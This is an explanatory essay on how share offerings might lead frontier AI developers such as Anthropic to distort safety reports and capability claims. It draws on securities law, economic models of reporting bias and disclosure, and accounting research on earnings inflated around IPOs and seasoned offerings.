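# How share offerings can distort AI companies' safety disclosures and capability claims

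## Share offerings, prospectuses and AI safety reports

A company that sells shares to the public must describe itself to buyers, and it has reasons to make the description flattering. A higher share price brings in more money for the company and makes its existing owners richer. Accounting researchers have studied for decades how companies present their earnings, prospects and risks around such sales, and how often the presentation misleads. In 2026 the question became relevant to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Several have recently listed their shares on an exchange or are preparing to. They also publish reports on the dangers of their own models that governments, customers and researchers rely on. The desire for a higher share price, which can lead a company to distort its earnings, might also lead it to distort its safety reports.

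### From confidential draft to public company

A company's first sale of shares to the public is its initial public offering (IPO), after which the shares trade on an exchange. In the United States, the company first files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. The main part of the form is the prospectus, a legal document for buyers of the shares that describes the company's business, accounts, owners, risks and plans for the money raised.

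A company usually submits the first draft of its prospectus confidentially, then revises it in response to comments from SEC staff before competitors or investors see any version. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, submitted its draft on 1 June 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the submission without giving a price or number of shares, and said it gave the company "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. Such notices are short because US law restricts what a company may tell the market before an offering.

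The company must publish the registration statement at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where executives and bankers present the shares to large investors. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and its shares began trading on 19 November, so outsiders had 24 days to study the document. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) puts its length at roughly 300 pages.

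Underwriters are the banks that buy the new shares from the company at a small discount and resell them. They collect orders during the roadshow and agree on the final price with the company. Anthropic at first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). It finally offered 980 million at $83 each and raised about $81.3 billion, the most any IPO has raised. The shares first traded publicly at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

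Insiders normally sign a lockup, an agreement not to sell their shares for a period after the IPO, often 180 days. In *Shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's template for this part of a prospectus, the lockup covers directors, executives and the holders of nearly all the company's stock.

A company listed in the United States files a report every quarter and audited accounts every year. It can also sell more shares later, in a seasoned offering. Anthropic may well need to do this. Ortutay reported that it had signed leases and other deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of that within twelve months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, put its cash before the IPO at $131 billion. A company that may need to sell more shares has a reason to care about its share price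 long after the first day of trading.

### Who gains from a high price, and when

Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in its offering, and existing holders sold the other 24 million or so. Each extra dollar on the offer price was worth about $956 million to the company and about $24 million to those holders, before fees.

Underwriters have competing interests in the offer price. Their fee is a percentage of the proceeds, which gives them a reason to want a higher price. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*, put that fee at 0.676% for Anthropic, so an extra dollar per share would have brought the banks less than $7 million in total. Their fees came to about $550 million, of which the two lead banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, took $113 million each, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan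 Stanley $113 million apiece*. But the banks also serve the investors who receive shares at the offer price and want it to be low. Tully estimated that Anthropic gave up roughly $20 billion by selling below the first day's closing price, and expected the banks to earn large commissions from the clients who made that gain. An underwriter most wants the sale to go through and the price to rise afterwards, and good news in the prospectus helps with both.

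For founders and staff, the price after the offering matters much more than the offer price. Anthropic's IPO covered only about 8.4% of the company's shares, including the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). Each of the seven co-founders held about 240 million shares, according to the filing (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, 2026). At $83 a share, each stake would be worth almost $20 billion. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity (Fore, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, 2026), which reduces what they personally stand to gain, although a higher price would still give them more to donate.

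The employees have made no such collective pledge, and their stake is larger than the founders' combined. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that they held about 1.8 billion options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average) and over 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity. A one-dollar move in the share price changes the value of those holdings by about $2.9 billion, or roughly $550,000 per person if the 5,300 people on the payroll held all of them. Cameron cites an estimate that the listing made nearly every employee a millionaire, which would include the people who test the models and write up the results.

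*Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists Amazon and Google among the early investors whose stakes gained value. Both companies, Google through its parent Alphabet, also bought new shares at the offer price in a $26 billion private sale alongside the IPO. They therefore benefited from a low offer price as buyers, although as shareholders they now benefit when the price rises.

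The lockup determines when insiders can turn these gains into cash, and Anthropic's is unusual. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, told Tully that he knew of no other offering in which employees and investors held so many shares with no lockup at all. Directors, officers and staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Another 1.3 billion shares can be sold in four stages between 15 December 2026 and 2 February 2027. The largest early release, of 1.7 billion shares, falls on the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, and later releases also follow earnings reports. As MarketWatch points out, insiders who are allowed to sell may not do so. But for about a year, the timetable repeatedly gives many of them a chance to sell just after the company reports its results.

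### Which AI developers have listed

SpaceX went public before Anthropic. The rocket company had recently merged with xAI, the AI developer that Elon Musk founded (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). It submitted its draft filing confidentially in April 2026 and published the filing on 20 May, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Trading began on 12 June. Existing shareholders sold no shares in the offering, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, so the company received all of the roughly $75 billion, less fees.

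OpenAI has started the process of selling shares but not finished it, so whatever it publishes about its models in the meantime comes from a company that expects to sell shares. Its confidential filing became public knowledge on 8 June through ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By November its president, Greg Brockman, said only that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

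Two Chinese developers listed before any of these companies. Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax the next day, both under Hong Kong's disclosure rules rather than the SEC's. Google has been listed since 2004 and Meta since 2012, so an IPO can no longer influence what they publish, but quarterly results and the need for capital can. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentioned Google's plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

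### Securities filings and safety reports

A prospectus includes a risk factors section, which lists what could harm an investment in the company. Listed companies repeat and update the list in their annual reports. Anthropic's risk factors took up about 90 pages of its filing, according to ABC News, and ranged from ordinary business hazards to the possibility that advanced AI threatens humanity.

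What belongs in such a document depends on materiality: a fact is material if it is likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. For an event that may never happen, the US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that its probability must be weighed against its size, so even an unlikely disaster can be material. But because materiality is judged from the investor's point of view, a grave danger that falls wholly on outsiders could be immaterial. If an AI model helped a stranger to commit a serious crime, the harm to the victims would count only so far as it affected the company. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Lauricella that the danger of AI systems acting on their own would affect investors through lawsuits, stricter rules, bigger security bills, delayed products or the loss of business customers'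 trust.

A prospectus is written for investors, analysts and their lawyers, though MarketWatch's columnist doubts that most investors ever open one. An independent auditor examines the annual accounts, SEC staff comment on the drafts, and the underwriters make their own inquiries because they share the legal liability. None of them vouches for the whole document. The auditor's opinion, for example, covers the accounts but not the risk factors or the company's description of what its technology can do.

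Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers who lose money can sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus. They need not prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors, underwriters and auditors can also be liable unless they show that they took proper care. Damages per share cannot exceed the offer price, so Anthropic's exposure on its main offering could in theory reach the whole $81.3 billion. Settlements in such cases, however, come to a small fraction of the sums at stake.

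Safety reports developed outside this system. In a safety report, a developer publicly describes a model's dangers, the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied. Developers often publish one with a new model as a "system card", and some also publish longer risk reports. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a standing policy that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and the steps it commits to take if it finds them. The readers of these documents are mostly researchers, officials, journalists and business customers, but investors have begun to read them too. Rolfes advised investors to search Anthropic's S-1 for material safety incidents, its testing and monitoring, and any sign that stronger safeguards could slow its product releases.

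The developer largely decides what goes into an AI safety report. It chooses the tests, usually runs them itself, decides in advance which results would be worrying, and writes the conclusion. Some developers invite outside evaluators to examine a model, on terms the two sides negotiate. Accounting standards require companies to calculate revenue in broadly the same way, but no similar standards govern how they measure a model's hacking ability. Safety reports also don't normally include an auditor's opinion.

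The penalties are smaller as well. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic's IPO raised that much from about 12,000 of its 980 million shares. Investors in a listed developer might also try to sue under the securities laws over a false safety report, but they would have to connect it to their decision to trade and to their losses.

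### Five forms of distortion

A company can mislead its readers without writing anything untrue, and this is less risky than making a false statement. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into corporate computer networks, and the model succeeds in six of twenty trials. If the developer reports two successes, anyone with access to the test records can show that the figure is wrong.

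The developer could instead report selectively. If ten of the trials used well-defended networks and the model failed in all of them, the developer could report only those ten. Every sentence in that report would be accurate, but the report would mislead readers. Outsiders would not notice the omission unless they knew about the other ten trials.

The developer can avoid giving figures by writing vaguely that the model "may have some offensive capabilities" and that "appropriate safeguards" are in place. That wording would fit no successes, six or twenty, so no later discovery can prove it wrong.

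The timing of a safety report can mislead even when the report is complete and correct, for instance if the developer holds it back until the week after it has priced its shares. The motive is hard to establish because delays often have ordinary causes. Anthropic's public filing lacked full results for the third quarter, in which its revenue growth had slowed, and some critics accused the company of hiding them. Mowshowitz rejected the charge. The quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, too soon to prepare full statements to the standard of an S-1, and the press already had the revenue figure. He expected the results to appear in the next amendment. That explanation is more plausible, but the filing date alone is consistent with both.

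The last form is a real change in conduct to improve a reported figure. Accounting researchers call it real activities management, and their usual example is a company that cuts research or maintenance to reach an earnings target. The AI developer might run five trials instead of twenty so that the model goes on sale before the quarter ends and its revenue counts towards that quarter's results. An auditor would find nothing to correct, since the sales took place and the developer described the five trials accurately. Customers would be using a model with weaknesses that the other fifteen trials might have exposed.

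## Why a company selling shares gains from distortion, and when investors see through it

Managers have a reason to inflate results to raise the share price even when investors expect them to, as Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. Investors discount reported results whether or not a particular manager inflates them, so they undervalue a company whose manager reports honestly. Economists had previously argued that this discount would remove the reason to inflate.

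### A model of inflated reports

In a simplified version of Stein's model, a company's shares are truly worth v and its manager reports v + b, where b is the inflation. Investors see only the total. They expect some amount of inflation, E, and subtract it, so the price is v + b − E. The manager cares about this price with weight w. Inflating also has a cost, (c/2)b², which could stand for legal risk or for future profits that the manager sacrifices to improve this year's figures. Because b is squared, small exaggerations are cheap and large ones are disproportionately expensive. The manager chooses b to maximise

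w(v + b − E) − (c/2)b².

A little more inflation gains the manager w per unit through the share price and costs cb per unit. The manager stops where the two are equal, at b = w/c. This amount does not depend on investors' expectation E.

Suppose v = 1, c = 4, and w is 0.2 in an ordinary year but 0.8 in a year when the company sells shares.

| | Ordinary year | Offering year |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, b = w/c | 0.05 | 0.20 |
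| Reported value | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Cost to the manager, (c/2)b² | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| Price if investors know w | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Price if investors expect an ordinary year | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Investors who know that w is 0.8 deduct 0.20 and pay the right price. The manager has borne a cost of 0.08 without getting a higher price. But an honest report would have been worse for the manager, because investors would still have deducted 0.20 and the manager would have lost 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 from the lower price. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. If investors stopped deducting, managers would have a reason to fool them.

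Investors who expect an ordinary year deduct only 0.05 and overpay by 0.15. They can make this mistake when a company has confidentially submitted a draft prospectus without announcing it. Even when they know about an offering, investors can misjudge the cost of inflating a report, c. If c is 2 and they believe it is 4, they deduct 0.20 from a report that the manager has inflated by 0.40. They can probably estimate c better for revenue, which companies have reported under common rules for decades, than for safety tests that each developer designs. Even for earnings, research on accruals suggests that investors often deduct too little.

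In Stein's own version, managers raise this year's earnings by giving up investments that would have returned more than the company's cost of capital. The weight they put on the share price is the fraction of their shares they are about to sell, and even a small fraction has a large effect. If the discount rate is 10% and an extra dollar of earnings this year raises investors' forecast for every later year by 50 cents, then by Stein's formula, managers who will sell just 2% of their shares would turn down any project that returns less than about 23%.

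Stein expected the problem to be worse at companies that must issue shares to pay for their investments, and milder at start-ups, whose current earnings are a poor guide to their future. According to one money manager, analysts joked that they didn't worry about high-tech start-ups' current earnings until they turned positive. At a fast-growing AI developer, the temptation should be to distort whatever investors do use to predict its future, such as revenue growth or a new model's test results.

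The model assumes that investors know the manager's motive. In 2000 the accounting researchers Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia dropped that assumption. In their model, as described in *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015), only the manager knows w, the weight on the price, so investors can deduct no more than the average inflation. If half of all companies have a w of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, investors in the earlier example deduct 0.125 from every report. They then overpay by 0.075 for the companies with a w of 0.8 and underpay by the same amount for the rest. In the full model, investors also respond less to every report because they can't tell how much of it is inflation. A prospectus that shows what insiders own and when they can sell therefore makes the company's other figures more useful.

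### Why silence should be bad news, and often isn't

A company can also leave a figure out. If sellers can prove what they know at no cost, buyers should treat silence as the worst possible news. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 reveal their averages. The rest then average 2.9, so any of them above 2.9 would look better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average of those still silent falls to 2.45, and everyone above that has a reason to reveal their average. This continues until only the worst students have nothing to gain.

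Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, applied the same reasoning to vague statements. If a seller who cannot lie labels a box "at least six apples", the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism" and showed that a salesman facing it does best to disclose everything. By this logic, when a developer writes only that its model "may have some offensive capabilities", a reader worried about safety should assume the most alarming result that fits the phrase.

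Companies nevertheless withhold a great deal. One reason, which Verrecchia modeled in 1983, is that disclosure can hurt the company that makes it. If revealing a grade average sets a student back by the equivalent of 0.25 points, everyone below 2.5 stays silent, and employers value the silent students at 2.25. A developer that explains in detail how its model broke into a network may help attackers and competitors, so its silence could be innocent. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, notes that this kind of harm may shrink over time, which would lead companies to release some results late.

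Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not affect the company's future earnings. In the explanation Smith presents, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Suppose one student in nine has no grade average to show, and these students are as able as the rest. Students below 2.5 can now hide among them, and employers value every silent student at 2.5, so a student with 2.0 gains half a point by saying nothing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a similar example in which a product test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result stays silent because buyers cannot tell whether the test went badly or was inconclusive.

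Dye's explanation fits AI safety testing well, since outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run. A safety framework can reduce this uncertainty. If a developer has promised to test every model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and a safety report omits the result, readers can infer that the developer either withheld the result or didn't run the test.

Milgrom also considered buyers who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and sensible buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst he mentioned. They can do this only if they know he had more facts, and readers of a selective safety report may not know that the company left any out.

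Frontier developers also write for both investors and regulators. Success in a hacking test may impress investors, who see a capable product, and alarm regulators, who see a danger. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news can provoke someone else into acting against the company. In some outcomes of that model, the company discloses only moderate values and withholds both very good and very bad ones. A developer that doesn't disclose a test result could therefore be withholding it because the model performed very well.

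### Effort that nobody measures

Pressure to improve a measured result can distort what a company reports, and it can also change the work behind that result. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. For instance, critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

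Their formal example is a homeowner who hires a contractor and could pay a bonus for finishing on time. For a fixed fee, the contractor will work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and care. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor moves every hour to speed. If the job is worthless without careful work, the homeowner does best to pay no bonus at all. This holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk and the homeowner can measure punctuality perfectly.

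For an AI developer, the share price can act like a bonus. It rewards sales growth and impressive launches more reliably than a long search for rare dangerous behaviour, because investors can see the growth and launches but mostly cannot see the search. Similarly, in Stein's model, managers are least likely to sacrifice investments that the accounts show clearly, such as new buildings and equipment, so cuts should fall on spending that outsiders cannot separate from ordinary costs. Extra weeks of safety testing could easily be spending of that kind, though evidence is needed to establish whether listed companies do cut safety spending.

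The contractor's complete neglect of careful work depends on effort on one task simply replacing effort on the other. When one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can help both. Training a model to follow instructions reliably may make it safer as well as easier to sell, so a developer has less reason to neglect it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest, and giving the second worker weaker financial incentives. A developer can put its safety testers in a separate team, but they still have a financial incentive if they own shares, as they probably do at Anthropic.

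### Where distortion should be worst

Since b = w/c, we should also expect the most distortion where w is high and the cost of inflating, c, is low. We can split that cost into two parts, c = k + qL, where k is the cost of inflating a figure at all, q is the chance that someone discovers the truth while the manager can still be penalized, and L is the size of the penalty. Wide discretion over what to measure and how to describe it lowers k, slow verification lowers q, and weak enforcement lowers L. Letting insiders sell early raises w.

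With k = 1, q = 0.5 and L = 6, the cost c is 4, as before, and the manager inflates by 0.20 in an offering year. If q, the chance of timely discovery, falls to 0.1, inflation rises to 0.50. Doubling the penalty L to 12 then lowers inflation only to about 0.36, because a penalty deters little when discovery is unlikely.

Companies have more discretion over safety reports than over revenue figures and face weaker penalties for distorting them, and outsiders may need years to learn whether a safeguard works. If investors cared equally about both, the model would predict more distortion in the safety reports. But investors probably care more about revenue, and a company gains little in the stock market from distorting a report that does not affect its share price. It could still have a motive to distort the report to influence other readers, such as regulators and business customers.

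*Voluntary disclosure, disclosure bias and real effects* (Beyer and Guttman, 2010) models an owner who sells new shares and can publish an exaggerated report at some cost. The owner's gain from each dollar of exaggeration equals the fraction of the company that the new investors receive. Anthropic sold about 8.4% of its shares in its IPO, so each extra dollar of perceived value would have moved only about eight cents from the new investors to the existing owners. But the early releases from its lockup allow insiders to sell many more shares within months, which could raise the fraction sold well above 8.4%.

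The strongest companies may distort less. Beyer and Guttman find that companies of middling value exaggerate most, though some of them stay silent and give up a profitable investment because a report would cost them too much. In the model in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026), managers who know that a setback is temporary cut investment to raise earnings and convince investors that the company is sound. Companies with strong fundamentals don't need to do this. Unlike the inflation in Stein's model, these cuts give investors some true information.

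### Returning to the market

A company that expects to sell shares again has a reason to be honest now. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, made a similar argument about sellers of goods. As Rasmusen (1989) summarises it in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers who expect future prices above their costs keep quality high to protect those profits. Investors' trust can give a company the same incentive. If that trust saves a company $1 billion a year in the cost of raising money, it is worth $10 billion at a 10% discount rate. A deception that brings in $5 billion but destroys the trust at once would therefore leave the company $5 billion worse off.

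Managers release bad news more often than the simple theories of silence predict. Smith mentions reputation and the fear of lawsuits as possible reasons.

This restraint is much weaker when investors take longer to discover the deception. If they would need 20 years, the loss of trust has a present value of only about $1.5 billion, which is less than the $5 billion gain. An employee who sells every share in the first year bears none of the loss.

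Anthropic needs more capital to meet its computing commitments, which gives it a reason to protect its reputation with investors but also a reason to want a high price at each new share sale. It is more likely to protect its reputation when the facts will come out before the next offering, as they usually do for annual revenue. But a claim about a model's safeguards may go untested until someone tries to misuse the model, and by then the company may have sold shares several times.

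## Inflated earnings around listings and later offerings

If managers inflate their reports most when they care most about the share price, earnings should look too high in the years when companies sell shares. Accounting researchers have tested this since the early 1990s, mainly by studying accruals, the adjustments that make reported earnings differ from cash flow. They mostly agree that accruals are unusually high in the year of an IPO, but disagree about whether managers inflate them on purpose and whether investors overpay as a result.

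### How accruals raise earnings

Suppose a company delivers $10 million of equipment in December and gives the customer until March to pay. The company counts the $10 million as revenue in December and records a receivable, which is money that a customer owes. Leaving costs aside, that year's earnings exceed cash received by $10 million. When the customer pays in March, cash rises but earnings do not, so total earnings and total cash received are equal over the two years.

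Without accruals, a company's results would swing depending on when its customers paid. But accruals depend on estimates. Suppose customers owe the company $200 million, and some will never pay. Managers who expect to lose 5% must deduct $10 million from this year's earnings. If they expect to lose only 2%, they deduct $4 million, and earnings are $6 million higher. If the losses turn out to be 5%, the company deducts the other $6 million from a later year's earnings. Accountants call this a reversal.

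Companies going public seem to make accounting estimates that raise their reported earnings. Teoh, Wong and Rao (1998), in *Are Accruals during Initial Public Offerings Opportunistic?*, studied 1,682 US companies that listed between 1980 and 1990. These companies set aside significantly less for bills customers might not pay than similar companies that were not selling shares. When they spread the cost of equipment over its useful life differently from their peers, their method tended to raise current earnings.

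Companies can do all of this without breaking a rule. At the time, a company going public could even change its accounting methods retroactively for every year shown in the prospectus, which made it easier to present a rising trend. Auditors generally deferred to managers on estimates that did not clearly violate the standards.

### Measuring the discretionary part

A fast-growing company has large accruals even if its managers are scrupulous, because more sales on credit mean more receivables. Researchers therefore need to estimate the accruals that growth alone would produce, and most use some version of a model that Jones published in 1991. Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), in *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, fitted this equation to other companies in the same industry and year, leaving out those that had recently sold shares:

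CA/A = a/A + b(ΔS/A) + e.

CA is current accruals, which are the year's increase in receivables, inventory and other short-term assets except cash, minus the increase in short-term operating debts such as unpaid supplier bills. A is total assets at the start of the year, and ΔS is the year's growth in sales. The coefficients a and b describe how accruals in that industry normally vary with sales, and e is the part the equation doesn't explain.

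The next step is to apply a and b to the company that went public. Its expected current accruals, as a share of assets, are

a/A + b(ΔS − ΔR)/A,

where ΔR is the increase in its receivables. Teoh and colleagues subtracted this increase because a company can buy extra sales by offering customers easy credit. They counted any accruals above the expected amount as discretionary.

Suppose a company has assets of 100, and its sales rise by 50 and its receivables by 20. If b is 0.10 and we ignore a, its expected current accruals are 0.10 × (50 − 20) = 3. If it reports 12, the other 9, or 9% of assets, count as discretionary. In a real example from the paper, Integrated Waste Services, which listed in 1990, had current accruals of 19.4% of assets. Based on the pattern at 21 companies in its industry, its expected accruals were 3.5% of assets, so the remaining 15.9% counted as discretionary.

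The word "discretionary" is too strong, because the figure is a residual. It includes everything that sales growth and industry don't explain, whether or not a manager chose it.

### Aggressive and conservative IPOs

In 1991 Jay Ritter reported that the shares of newly listed companies did much worse over three years than those of comparable older companies. Teoh and colleagues suspected that inflated earnings had led investors to overpay. For 1,649 US IPOs from 1980 to 1992, they calculated discretionary accruals from each company's first annual accounts after listing and used them to sort the companies into four equal groups. They then measured three-year returns, starting a few months after the accounting year ended so that investors could already have seen the figures.

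| Group | Median discretionary accruals, % of assets | Three-year return relative to the market, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Most conservative | −14.9 | −7.2 |
| Second | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| Third | 10.1 | −11.2 |
| Most aggressive | 39.8 | −37.9 |

The most aggressive group earned roughly 15 to 30 percent less than the most conservative, depending on the benchmark and the method of adding up monthly returns. Most of the underperformance was in that one group. On the measure in the table, the other three did only slightly worse than the market.

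The companies' later accounts were consistent with inflated earnings at listing. The median company's discretionary accruals fell from 4% of assets in the IPO year to almost nothing three years later. Over the same years, net income fell relative to the industry's while cash flow improved, so earnings no longer exceeded cash flow as they had at listing.

Teoh and colleagues warned that their evidence "does not prove that managers intentionally" inflate earnings. Managers might have been sincerely too optimistic, or might have taken their companies public when accruals happened to be high. Outright violations seem to have been rare. Of the 485 companies in the sample that went public between 1980 and 1985, only six appeared on a list of 159 companies that the SEC had caught breaking its reporting rules.

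High accruals also predict poor returns at companies that are not selling shares. Teoh and colleagues estimated that this general tendency explained about 29% of the link between accruals and returns after an IPO, and attributed the rest to something particular to IPOs.

### Growth that looks like manipulation

An IPO brings in a lot of cash, and a growing company may spend some of it on inventory. Suppose the company in the earlier example does this, and inventory accounts for 9 of its 12 in current accruals. Buying inventory reduces cash but does not affect earnings until the company sells the goods. The Jones model would still show discretionary accruals of 9, even though the managers had not raised reported earnings.

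Armstrong, Foster and Taylor (2016), in *Abnormal Accruals in Newly Public Companies*, concluded that the high accruals come mostly from companies investing IPO money in working capital, the inventory and receivables that a business needs to operate. If managers inflate accruals to profit from them, companies with higher accruals should get higher offer prices or higher valuations after listing, or their insiders should make more money trading the shares. Armstrong and colleagues found no sign of any of these. However, they found that correcting the accruals measure for the investment of IPO money made it better at detecting misreporting, which suggests that some misreporting did occur.

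Ball and Shivakumar (2008), in *Earnings quality at initial public offerings*, had already made the stronger claim that companies going public report more conservatively than private companies do, because public investors demand better accounts and because auditors, boards, analysts, the press and potential litigants watch more closely. Their evidence came from British IPOs and the same US sample that Teoh and colleagues had used, according to Ahmad-Zaluki, Campbell and Goodacre (2009), in *Earnings management in Malaysian IPOs*.

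Ball and Shivakumar also objected to dividing accruals by the assets a company had before its IPO. If the company in the example raises 90 in its offering and its assets grow from 100 to 190, discretionary accruals of 9 are 9% of its opening assets but only about 6% of its average assets for the year. Raising 90 is realistic, since IPO proceeds in a later US sample averaged 90% of assets.

Other errors bias the estimates in the same direction. Teoh and colleagues calculated current accruals from changes in the balance sheet, as was usual before companies had to publish cash flow statements. *Errors in Estimating Accruals* shows that mergers can distort the results of this method. A company that buys a competitor takes over its receivables and inventory, and the increase looks like accruals even though the buyer has made no extra sales. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh found that Jones-type models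 also produce errors when companies grow normally, partly because companies build up inventory for sales they expect next year and the equation includes only this year's sales.

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, can be counted without estimating normal accruals. Jang and Park (2025), in *The Quality of Financial Reporting Around Initial Public Offerings*, examined 1,922 US IPOs from 2002 to 2023 and found 156 companies that had restated their pre-IPO accounts, 41 during registration and 115 after listing. Newly listed companies were less likely to restate after the offering than comparable companies that had been public for longer. This supports Ball and Shivakumar, although restatements only reveal errors that somebody found and the company admitted. They don't reveal choices that were optimistic but permissible, such as a low provision for bad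 debts.

Companies that restated their financial statements after listing had significantly higher discretionary accruals before the IPO than the rest. Discretionary accruals therefore contain some information about misreporting, even if much of their size reflects growth.

### Before the IPO or before the lockup ends

Earnings can raise the offer price only if the company announces them before the offering. Teoh and colleagues used accounts that covered a full year, including months after the offering, so they could not tell whether companies had inflated earnings in time to affect the price.

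*When and Why do IPO Firms Manage Earnings?* (Ertimur, Sletten and colleagues, 2017) examined quarterly accounts from more than 3,000 US IPOs between 1990 and 2013. It found no inflation in the last quarter reported before listing, when abnormal accruals were slightly negative on average. Accruals were abnormally high in the quarter when the lockup expired and early investors could start to sell, and in the quarter before that. About a year later, abnormal accruals turned negative, as one would expect if managers had reported later earnings early.

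The pattern depended on who wanted to sell. Ertimur and colleagues predicted how much selling each company would see from facts known in advance, such as the share of its stock under lockup, and found high accruals only where they expected heavy selling. The likely sellers were venture capital funds and other large early investors, who often sit on the board and influence managers' pay and careers. Accruals were higher when outside directors and large owners sold more than they bought, but only if the company's officers did not sell. Officers who inflate earnings and then sell their shares run a high risk of being sued.

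Abnormal accruals were also lower at companies that faced more scrutiny. In the 2016 version of the paper, abnormal accruals in the quarter before expiry were more than 1% of assets for most companies, but below 0.1% for those in the top 25% by size or number of analysts.

This timing may explain the older results. Ertimur and colleagues found that accruals for the whole IPO year were abnormally high, at 1.9% of assets, only when the lockup ended within that accounting year. Otherwise they were close to zero.

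That comparison also has a more innocent explanation. If a company's 180-day lockup ends before its accounting year, the company must have listed early in that year, so it has had longer to spend its IPO money on inventory. Ertimur and colleagues adjusted for the size of the proceeds in their main quarterly tests. The later reversal and the link to predicted selling are also hard to explain by inventory alone.

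On this evidence, Anthropic's 2026 results would be the ones to suspect, because the largest early release from the lockup comes soon after them. But the median company in the sample had assets of $68 million, and few new listings have attracted as much attention as Anthropic's. The findings for closely watched companies suggest that any inflation of its accounting earnings should be very small.

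### Later offerings

A company making a seasoned offering already has a record of public accounts, so researchers can more easily examine its earnings before the sale. Rangan (1998), in *Earnings management and the performance of seasoned equity offerings*, found that signs of managed earnings in the year around an offering predicted weaker earnings and poorer share returns in the following year. He concluded that investors temporarily overvalue such companies and are later disappointed.

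Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), in *Earnings management and the underperformance of seasoned equity offerings*, reached a similar conclusion from accruals before the sale. High discretionary accruals predicted poor returns more strongly, and for longer, at companies that sold shares than at those that did not. In a 1995 working paper on the same question, they reported that the most aggressive quarter of issuers lost 48% over four years relative to their benchmark, while the most conservative quarter lost 7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argued that investors had naively assumed that the earnings trend from before the offering would continue.

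*Do firms mislead investors by overstating earnings before seasoned equity offerings?* (Shivakumar, 2000) also found inflated earnings but argued that they did not mislead investors. In this account, investors work out that earnings are too high and mark the shares down when the company announces the offering. Companies inflate earnings because investors will mark them down anyway, as in Stein's model, where an honest manager suffers the same discount as everyone else.

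The two sides differ over when the price should correct. If investors are naive, the shares should fall over the following years, as the promised earnings fail to appear. Under Shivakumar's theory, the price corrects at the announcement, and he attributed the apparent later losses to faulty tests. Such tests are fragile because they require an estimate of the return the shares should have earned over several years, and a small monthly error adds up.

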